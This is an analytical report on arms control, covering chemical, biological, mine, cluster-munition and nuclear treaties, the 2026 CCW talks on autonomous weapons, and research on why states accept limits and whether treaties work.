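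Russia used its veto in the Security Council to end the investigation that had blamed Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. It had no veto in the OPCW, where members can decide by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. In 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step made the government admit what it had kept. Inspectors gained wider access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and then wanted to examine more than 100 sites.

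Six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had used it. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. The listing does little to help inspectors find them, because industry inspectors look for tonnes of material and an assassin needs less than a gram. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill, and laboratories found a similar agent in his body. Russia denied responsibility for both poisonings.

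The OPCW has found the riot-control agent CS in samples from the front line in Ukraine. The convention allows police to use CS but bans it as a method of warfare. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denies this.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and nearly 190 states have joined. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

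The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three founding sponsors. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but no inspector had a right to visit the plant. No leader in Moscow admitted that the programme existed until President Boris Yeltsin did in 1992.

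Inspections would be harder to design for biological weapons than for chemical weapons or nuclear material. With enough nutrients, a bacterial culture that doubles every hour becomes almost 17 million times larger in a day (2²⁴). A state therefore does not need a large stock, and no quantity of germs can serve as a warning threshold as 8 kg of plutonium does. Vaccine plants also use much of the same equipment as weapons plants.

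In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that a determined cheat could evade the visits, while honest states would expose their companies' secrets and their research on defences against germ warfare. Supporters replied that the visits would at least make a large programme like the Soviet one harder to hide. The negotiations required consensus, so they collapsed.

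The parties created a working group in December 2022 to discuss verification again, along with other measures. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it had reached no agreement by then. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, without explaining how it would work. As of 2026, the convention still has no inspections, and parties' annual reports on their laboratories remain voluntary in practice.

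### Bans that the leading holders refused

The United States and Russia joined both of these conventions but have not joined three later bans. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention forbids anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids most bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives, many of which don't explode on impact and can injure people years later. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) forbids nuclear weapons entirely.

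The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of all three. In the final negotiations on the mine ban in 1997, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean border, where it relied on mines to slow an invasion. The other governments refused, and the United States left the talks.

The TPNW lets a nuclear-armed state join before or after it disarms. A state that joins before disarming must take its weapons out of operation at once and destroy them by an agreed deadline. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. The negotiators left the parties to choose later which body would verify disarmament, so the treaty has no ready equivalent of the OPCW's inspectors.

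Both of the conventional bans have recently lost members. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Convention, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. All five states border Russia, which never joined. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension and a state at war remains bound until the fighting ends.

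Lithuania also left the cluster-munitions treaty in March 2025. The treaty still has 112 parties, according to the *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). A working paper for the same conference (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) acknowledges new transfers and use of the weapons. Ukraine and Russia have both fired them, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

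### Whether such bans change behaviour

Supporters argue that a ban makes a weapon shameful even for states that reject it. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues), researchers at an Uppsala University workshop say the cluster-munitions treaty has done real damage to the reputations of those who use the weapons. Some behaviour outside the treaties fits this view. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped after the 1990s, even among states that never joined the ban. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, though it was never obliged to.

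Parties have also given up weapons they held in large numbers. Belarus, a close ally of Russia, destroyed more than three million mines it inherited from the Soviet Union.

Sceptics answer that states join when they don't expect to need the weapon and leave when they do. The five withdrawals from the mine ban support this view, as does the American decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine when ordinary shells ran short. A ban that only one side observes can also put that side at a disadvantage, which is the reason Russia's neighbours gave for leaving. Textron was already short of orders, so the ban may have influenced its decision to stop making cluster munitions less than campaigners believe.

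The evidence suggests that these bans reduce trade, production and casual use, because those depend on companies and governments with something to lose and no urgent need for the weapon. The bans do little to restrain a state that is fighting for survival or expects to be. Even this limited effect is hard to find for nuclear weapons. Some banks and pension funds avoid companies that make them, but no nuclear-armed state has cut its arsenal because of the TPNW.

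### Blinding lasers: a ban before deployment

By the early 1990s, several armies were developing lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes at long range. In October 1995, before any army had deployed these weapons widely, states agreed a protocol banning them. China had already offered such a laser for export, and the United States cancelled a programme to develop a similar weapon around the time of the agreement.

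The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol, which required little of them. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and dazzling sensors, even if these sometimes injure someone's eyes. The protocol bans use and transfer but does not cover laboratory research, and it has no inspections. No army has made blinding lasers a regular weapon since.

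That record may be due as much to the nature of the weapon as to the law. An army can already kill the soldier it would have blinded, and blinding him instead would cause outrage. Banning the weapon early still mattered, because no army had yet built its tactics around it and few officers or manufacturers had a reason to defend it.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The blinding-laser protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. Many governments want a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons. The Turkish news outlet Anews describes these as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. Their operator may not know exactly what they will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone whose operator chooses each target is not autonomous in this sense,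 and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

It is too late to ban autonomous weapons before they are used, as states did with blinding lasers in 1995. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, writes in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that these weapons are already in use and spreading. They also have more military value than blinding lasers. A drone that can finish its attack without an operator still works when the enemy jams its radio link, as often happens in Ukraine.

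An expert group has led the CCW's work on the subject since 2017, according to SIPRI. In September 2026 it adopted by consensus a report that listed elements for a possible agreement but left open whether the agreement should be legally binding. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their timetable as 25 days of talks, with a draft in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

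The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises its argument that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and that governments could adopt and update voluntary rules faster as the technology changed. The United States also argued that a treaty would create different rules for states that ratified it and states that did not. It claimed that autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians compared with weapons that lack them.

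The point about speed has some merit, since ratifying an amendment can take years. But a voluntary text could not settle what existing law requires. Under that law, an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. That law has no rule on how much an operator must know or control when a machine makes the final choice of target. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

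### The decision of 21 November 2026

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November. They decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Accounts of other countries' positions conflict. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, lists China among the states open to a protocol, and France and Germany among the opponents of a binding one. Yet both European countries appear among the states behind a joint working paper on the talks from the year before, published by the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (2025).

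In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text changed. The proposal before the conference was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the supporters of a treaty replaced "protocol" with an instrument that would have binding and non-binding parts. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 the phrase had been removed and "negotiate" replaced with "elaborate".

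Under the final decision, the expert group will develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) and Anews. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

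Nakamitsu is right that the decision rules nothing out, and diplomats now have a deadline and a text to draft. But a state that opposes binding rules has two chances to block them, first while the group drafts the text and again when states decide its legal force. It can also agree to strict wording, expecting that it will never become law.

### Negotiating without a veto

The mine and cluster-munitions bans both began with disappointment in the CCW. In 1996 its parties agreed to restrict mines but not to ban them, and Canada invited willing governments to write a ban of their own. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, in what became the Oslo Process. Wan and colleagues identify four differences from the CCW: governments had to accept the goal before they took part, they worked to a two-year deadline, the rules allowed voting, and campaign groups joined the talks. Requiring governments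 to accept the goal first kept out those that would have come only to weaken the text.

The General Assembly offers another route, since it decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the same text days later by 154 votes to 3. It also launched the negotiations that produced the TPNW.

*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, points to a third possibility within the CCW itself. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a negotiating conference if a majority of parties agree. A majority is 65, and 66 parties have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. That would be just enough if all of them were willing to override the United States and Russia. But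 Article 8 might not remove the veto, because it requires the conference to adopt any new protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

Whichever route they choose, supporters of a treaty have to decide how much they would give up to include the main military powers. The American and Russian objections in Geneva suggest that a text both could accept would add little to existing law. A stricter treaty without them would leave some of the leading developers free to continue, but it could still restrain its members' exports and purchases. It might work less well than the mine ban did, because a mine maker has few other uses for its factory, while the cameras, chips and software in an autonomous drone come from a large civilian market that a boycott of arms makers would not affect.

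## Why do states accept some of these treaties and refuse others?

States that reject a ban usually expect to need the weapon. But governments have limited or given up weapons they valued, sometimes by agreement with their main enemy. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that such agreements can serve both sides, because enemies may share an interest in avoiding war and spending less on weapons.

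One of Schelling's main examples was surprise attack. If two states can each destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Measures that protect both sides' missiles weaken that reason and make both states safer. In an essay reprinted in Dædalus, Schelling (2005) called this "military collaboration with potential enemies" and saw it as part of defence policy, not a substitute for it.

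States that share an interest in limits may still disagree on the terms. Each side wants the best deal it can get, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out, so a state may turn down a useful agreement in the hope of a better one. Governments may even use a treaty to gain an advantage over their rivals. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time when it negotiated the ABM Treaty.

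Sceptics doubt that hostile states will ever limit weapons that matter to them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group that cites the strategist Colin Gray, adds that the United States tends to overlook violations to keep negotiations going. The INF Treaty is evidence against the first claim, since the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States destroyed 846. The second claim has more support, because the United States stayed in the treaty for years while accusing Russia of breaking it.

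### When inspectors learn too much

States may refuse limits because they fear that others will cheat. A state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors might also learn about its weaknesses. For example, a visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also show an enemy how to attack the base. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and give it as a further reason why states refuse limits.

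Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if it is caught, compared with keeping a treaty. If the chance of detection is p, the average gain from cheating is 30 × (1 − p) − 20 × p, or 30 − 50p. This is zero when p is 0.6, so the state gains on average from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 60%.

Now suppose the treaty saves each side 10 in arms costs. It is worth signing only if the secrecy lost to inspection at the 60% level is worth less than 10. If that loss is 6, each side is 4 better off. If it is 15, both would rather keep arming, even if neither intended to cheat. If satellites alone can detect 60% of cheating, the two sides need no inspectors and keep the full saving of 10. If undetected cheating gains 80 instead of 30, the required detection rate rises to 80%, and inspectors would probably have to see more.

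In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. The inspecting state could use what it learns to attack or to build better weapons. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions. The model implies that limiting a technically advanced state to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when the state is supposed to have none.

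Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War it obstructed inspectors for years, although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security organisation that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether an inspection request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is hard to establish, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons too.

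Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships without any inspections, because spies and journalists could easily see such large ships under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which France insisted on. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

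The INF talks show that governments can reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. Later proposals covered fewer sites and used sensors that revealed little about permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risk, concluding that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman argues in a later book that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

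The trade-off explains less well why New START has no successor. American and Russian inspectors had visited each other's bases for nine years, so both governments had already found a level of openness they could accept. Secrecy played some part in the breakdown. When Putin suspended the treaty in 2023, he complained that the United States wanted to inspect bomber bases that Ukraine had attacked with what he alleged was Western help. But the main American objection to keeping the limits was China's build-up, which a two-state model leaves out.

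### Telling weapons from civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the prospects for agreement depend on two features of a technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert civilian versions into weapons. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart.

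The second feature, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who visit a drone factory to look for armed models may also learn about many other military drones and commercial secrets. Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant learn much less about a country's tanks and aircraft, or about its other industries.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these two tests to 24 weapons technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases in all.

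| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970 and early satellites; states agreed limits fairly easily | Warships, aircraft and artillery; states relied on spies and satellites or restricted what inspectors could see |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology and chemical weapons; some agreements include intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970; states agreed almost no limits |

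Their account of nuclear inspections is persuasive. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no danger to their armed forces beyond the nuclear programme. They also thought inspections could show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb and so had given it no reason to attack.

By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, although the American and Soviet governments both saw that a race to build them could make war more likely. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans refused but could not prove that it was harmless. By then satellites also supported much military and commercial activity, so inspecting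 them would have exposed many other secrets. In June 1979, while these talks were making little progress, the same two governments signed SALT II on missiles. This comparison supports the theory better than most because relations between the two countries were the same in both negotiations.

The theory explains the Biological Weapons Convention less well. Modern biotechnology is in the group of technologies on which Vaynman and Volpe would expect no agreement. They still count the convention as support for the theory because it has no effective verification. But the theory explains only why the convention lacks inspectors, not why states signed it. Some states may have signed because they had little to lose. The United States, for example, had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

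The scoring also involves judgement. Vaynman and Volpe group chemical technology with technologies that have few uses because armies used chemical weapons for only a few tasks, even though chemical technology is everywhere in civilian industry. Only two of the 29 cases fall in the most favourable group. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the least favourable group.

### Why near-equals agree and rising powers wait

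In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union turned it down. Eight years later the two countries agreed to a similar freeze in SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, which made inspectors unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe instead credit changes that let analysts tell military missiles from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the space programme used the same boosters and sites as the military. By 1971 military missiles were in silos, while space rockets had become larger and used separate launch sites.

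A third explanation is that the balance of power had changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved that lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up. All three changes happened in the same few years, so this comparison cannot show which mattered most.

The third explanation does show why a rising power resists a freeze. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one state has 1,000 missiles and its rival has 400 but adds 100 a year. A freeze today would hold the rival at 40% of the leader's force. If the rival waits six years and the leader builds nothing, the two will be equal. By accepting a freeze, the rival would save money but give up the stronger bargaining position it expects to have later. The leader has the opposite incentive, because a freeze would stop its lead from shrinking. China's reluctance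 to negotiate while it builds up its nuclear forces fits this reasoning.

Equal limits work better between states that are already close to equal, because neither has to accept a permanent disadvantage. Such limits also avoid an argument over which side deserves more, and governments can defend them more easily at home. After SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, the US Congress asked that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

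But states have sometimes accepted unequal limits. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. Japan had reason to accept because the United States could have built ships much faster without a treaty. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. By 1934 Japan's leaders no longer accepted the lower ratio, and they gave notice that Japan would leave. A state may therefore care more about what it expects to happen without a treaty than about whether the two sides are equal when they sign.

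### Why most states have stayed without the bomb

The NPT divides its parties into two classes, yet nearly every country has joined it, so equal treatment cannot explain why states accept it. One explanation is that the treaty is a bargain in which states give up the bomb because their neighbours do the same. Another is that it is a cartel in which the strongest states force the rest to comply.

According to Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, Coe and Vaynman argue in a 2015 article on superpower collusion that most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. A small number would build a bomb anyway, so the United States and the Soviet Union had to coerce them, which was feasible only because there were so few. The superpowers had to act together because if only one pressured its allies, the other could exploit the resulting quarrels.

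Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to trouble with allies that had recently acquired nuclear weapons. France had become a difficult member of NATO, and China had fallen out with the Soviet Union. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same forum, thinks West Germany worried Soviet leaders more than China did. He also argues that the superpowers grew closer mainly because each could now destroy the other. Nuti disputes Coe and Vaynman's account of the superpowers' motives but does not deny that they cooperated.

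The collusion account does not explain Pakistan's case well. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces, and rivalry with the Soviet Union became more important to it than stopping a new nuclear state. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said his government still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

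South Korea and Japan did not build bombs after North Korea's first test in 2006, though both have advanced nuclear industries, so states do not refrain only because their neighbours do. American promises to defend them are a likely reason, though Hal Brands, another contributor to the forum, asks whether the promises mattered more than the American troops who backed them up. Volpe (2018) describes how Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea used the possibility of building a bomb to demand more military help from the United States, while Japan used it to seek the return of Okinawa. A promise of defence may therefore restrain an ally while also rewarding it for threatening to build a bomb.

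France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960 despite the security guarantee it had as a NATO member. French leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

Another explanation is that states have come to see acquiring the bomb as illegitimate and fear the disgrace of doing so. This explanation fits India poorly. The Indian government celebrated its 1998 nuclear tests, and ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main export restriction even though India remained outside the NPT.

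No single explanation fits all these cases. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, credit a combination of American pressure, international institutions and norms with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* adds that fewer states can get what they need for a bomb when suppliers act as a cartel, and that rivalry between great powers makes such a cartel harder to maintain.

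If cooperation between great powers has held back proliferation, the decline of that cooperation should make new nuclear states more likely. Petrovics (2026) argues that cooperation between the United States, Russia and China has collapsed even though all three would still benefit from it. No country has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea, but a weapons programme can take many years, so it is too early to count this as evidence against the collusion account.

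## Which kind of treaty has worked, and how do we know?

Since the 1960s, nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than many governments feared. Most of the warheads built during the Cold War no longer exist, and nuclear testing has almost stopped. Treaties may explain these changes, but so may American pressure on would-be nuclear states and the end of the Cold War.

| | Earlier | Latest | Treaties | Main rival explanation |
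|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear-armed states** | Forecast of 15 or 20 by 1975 | 9 in 2026 | NPT | American alliances and sanctions |
| **Nuclear warheads** | About 70,300 in 1986 | About 12,187 in 2026 | INF Treaty, START I, New START | The end of the Cold War |
| **Nuclear tests** | More than 2,000 from 1945 to 1996 | 10 since then | CTBT | The states that tested most had already stopped |

President John F. Kennedy made the forecast in March 1963, when four states had the bomb. By 1975 only six or seven did, depending on whether India's single test counts. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban at the time, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But 31 countries have at some point been able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, so technical difficulty only partly explains why fewer countries built the bomb than he forecast.

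*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives the 1986 warhead figure, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives the 2026 figure. Both are estimates, because most nuclear-armed states keep their numbers secret.

### States that join because they never wanted the bomb

More than 190 countries have joined the NPT and only North Korea has left, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. No country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty's safeguards, but Baker cites a count of seven non-nuclear-weapon states that pursued the bomb while they were parties: Iran (which denies it), Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia.

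States choose whether to join, so this apparent success may not be due to the treaty. A state with no interest in nuclear weapons loses little by promising not to build them. Imagine 100 states, of which 20 want the bomb, and a treaty that changes nobody's plans. The 80 uninterested states join, and so do five of the others, to obtain reactors or avoid suspicion. About 6% of the 85 members are pursuing a bomb, compared with all 15 non-members. A researcher who compared only those two groups would wrongly conclude that the treaty had been very effective.

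CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why researchers cannot simply remove the uninterested states from the data. Some governments wanted the bomb but joined the treaty under pressure from allies, then found that inspections made a weapons programme too risky. In other countries, a new government may have regretted its predecessor's decision to join but could not expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. The treaty restrained these governments, but from outside they look the same as those that never wanted a bomb.

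Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, given its characteristics, and then compared members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. According to CSIS, they estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 6.65% for a non-member. Members were also less likely to succeed in getting the bomb.

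Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Governments can hide their desire for a bomb, so two countries with opposite intentions may look alike in the data. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers their answer the most credible statistical one so far but doubts that anyone can prove cause and effect with these data. Few states have sought the bomb, and they have done so in secret, so reclassifying a handful of programmes can change a finding. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

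The comparison could also understate the NPT's effect, because the treaty affects non-members too. Exporters refuse to sell them some equipment, and they have fewer nuclear-armed neighbours to fear than they might have had without the treaty.

### American sanctions and alliances

South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, but that was not enough to stop its secret weapons programme. The United States put its alliance and financial help in doubt, and in January 1976 South Korea gave up a plan to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

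Nicholas Miller, an American political scientist, thinks that threats of this kind explain much of the decline in proliferation. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he addresses the common objection that sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear programme already under way. From the late 1970s, American law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sought the bomb. Governments that relied on the United States could see what they would lose by starting a programme, so they did not start one. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with less to lose, and sanctions on them failed. A list of the sanctions the United States imposed therefore leaves out the cases in which the threat alone worked.

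Miller tested the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), using data on countries from 1950 to 2000. He found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policy began. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, reviewers of his later book found the case for sanctions convincing.

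The decline in new programmes also fits other explanations. Exporters were agreeing common rules in the mid-1970s, and some of the NPT's most capable members were ratifying it, West Germany and Italy in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Miller's comparison between states that depended on the United States and states that did not is better evidence, since the treaty was open to both. But dependent states also tended to have American protection, so they had less need for a bomb of their own.

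According to a study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, the non-proliferation regime (the treaty, its inspections and export controls) discourages states from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. This fits Miller's account, in which only the most determined governments start one despite the likely consequences.

The historian Francis Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States combined treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive military action in one policy to keep both friends and enemies from getting the bomb. A shorter version for War on the Rocks adds arms sales and export controls. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether the treaty or American pressure kept states from getting the bomb. An IAEA report of a violation gives governments grounds for sanctions, and the report matters because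 sanctions may follow. But his argument is hard to test, because the policy includes so many tools that almost any state that stayed without the bomb could count as a success for it.

Both accounts suggest that the NPT would work less well without American pressure. Miller (2019) recommended making relief from sanctions prompt and meaningful when a state agrees to a deal, so that sanctions remain useful. But the United States left the 2015 agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions while the IAEA was still confirming that Iran was complying. Other governments may conclude that giving up a programme does not guarantee relief.

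### The end of the Cold War and the fall in warheads

Reduction treaties are harder to study statistically because they involve so few states. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that the world has built some 125,000 warheads, about 97% of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. A researcher can compare NPT members with non-members, but has no second pair of Cold War superpowers without treaties to compare with these two. Better relations may also have led to both the treaties and the cuts.

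The American nuclear stockpile was shrinking long before any treaty required cuts. It fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 22,217 in late 1989 and 5,113 in 2009, according to Pentagon figures quoted in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. Part of the early decline came from retiring old weapons as missiles became more accurate. The Soviet arsenal grew for most of that early period, so the world total did not peak until 1986.

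Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the worldwide reduction in nuclear weapons happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit more recent treaties. The United States dismantled an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in that decade and only 69 in 2023, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*. No treaty required it to dismantle warheads. START I limited deployed weapons and did not enter into force until December 1994.

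One of the largest nuclear arms cuts happened without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground missiles, and would take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made similar promises eight days later. Thousands of warheads left service over the next few years without inspections. American short-range weapons, which no treaty limited, declined at least as fast as the long-range weapons covered by START I. This suggests that the end of the Cold War was the main cause of the cuts.

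Treaties still made some difference. When the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of its warheads were in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. A 1992 protocol to START I committed all three countries to join the NPT without nuclear weapons, and the last warheads had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. If the three had kept them, there might be twelve nuclear-armed states today. American money and promises about their security also helped persuade the three governments, and Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

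The best evidence that New START worked comes from a period when relations between the United States and Russia were getting worse. Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads when the treaty entered into force, already below the ceiling of 1,550. The number rose to almost 1,800 by September 2016. Russia then cut it to 1,444 by the treaty's deadline in February 2018, four years after annexing Crimea. Friendlier relations cannot explain that cut, though some of the rise and fall may reflect the replacement of old missiles.

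The treaty's expiry also tests whether its ceiling was holding numbers down. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, estimated that the United States and Russia could deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more. If they do, the ceiling was probably limiting them, although the United States might have expanded anyway in response to China.

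The world total of nuclear warheads can fall during a build-up because it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. It fell from 12,241 to 12,187 between January 2025 and January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026). The number available for military use rose over the same period, from 9,614 to 9,745.

The link between treaty and result is clearer for chemical weapons, because inspectors watched states destroy their declared stocks. But the United States might have destroyed most of its chemical weapons without the Chemical Weapons Convention, because Congress had ordered it to do so in 1985, eight years before governments signed the treaty. The treaty may have mattered more in Russia, which received foreign money to help destroy its stock.

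### Why nuclear testing almost stopped

States averaged about 40 nuclear tests a year between 1945 and 1996. Since the CTBT opened for signature in September 1996, India and Pakistan have carried out two each and North Korea six, and none of the three had signed the treaty. The usual count treats several explosions set off together at one site as a single test.

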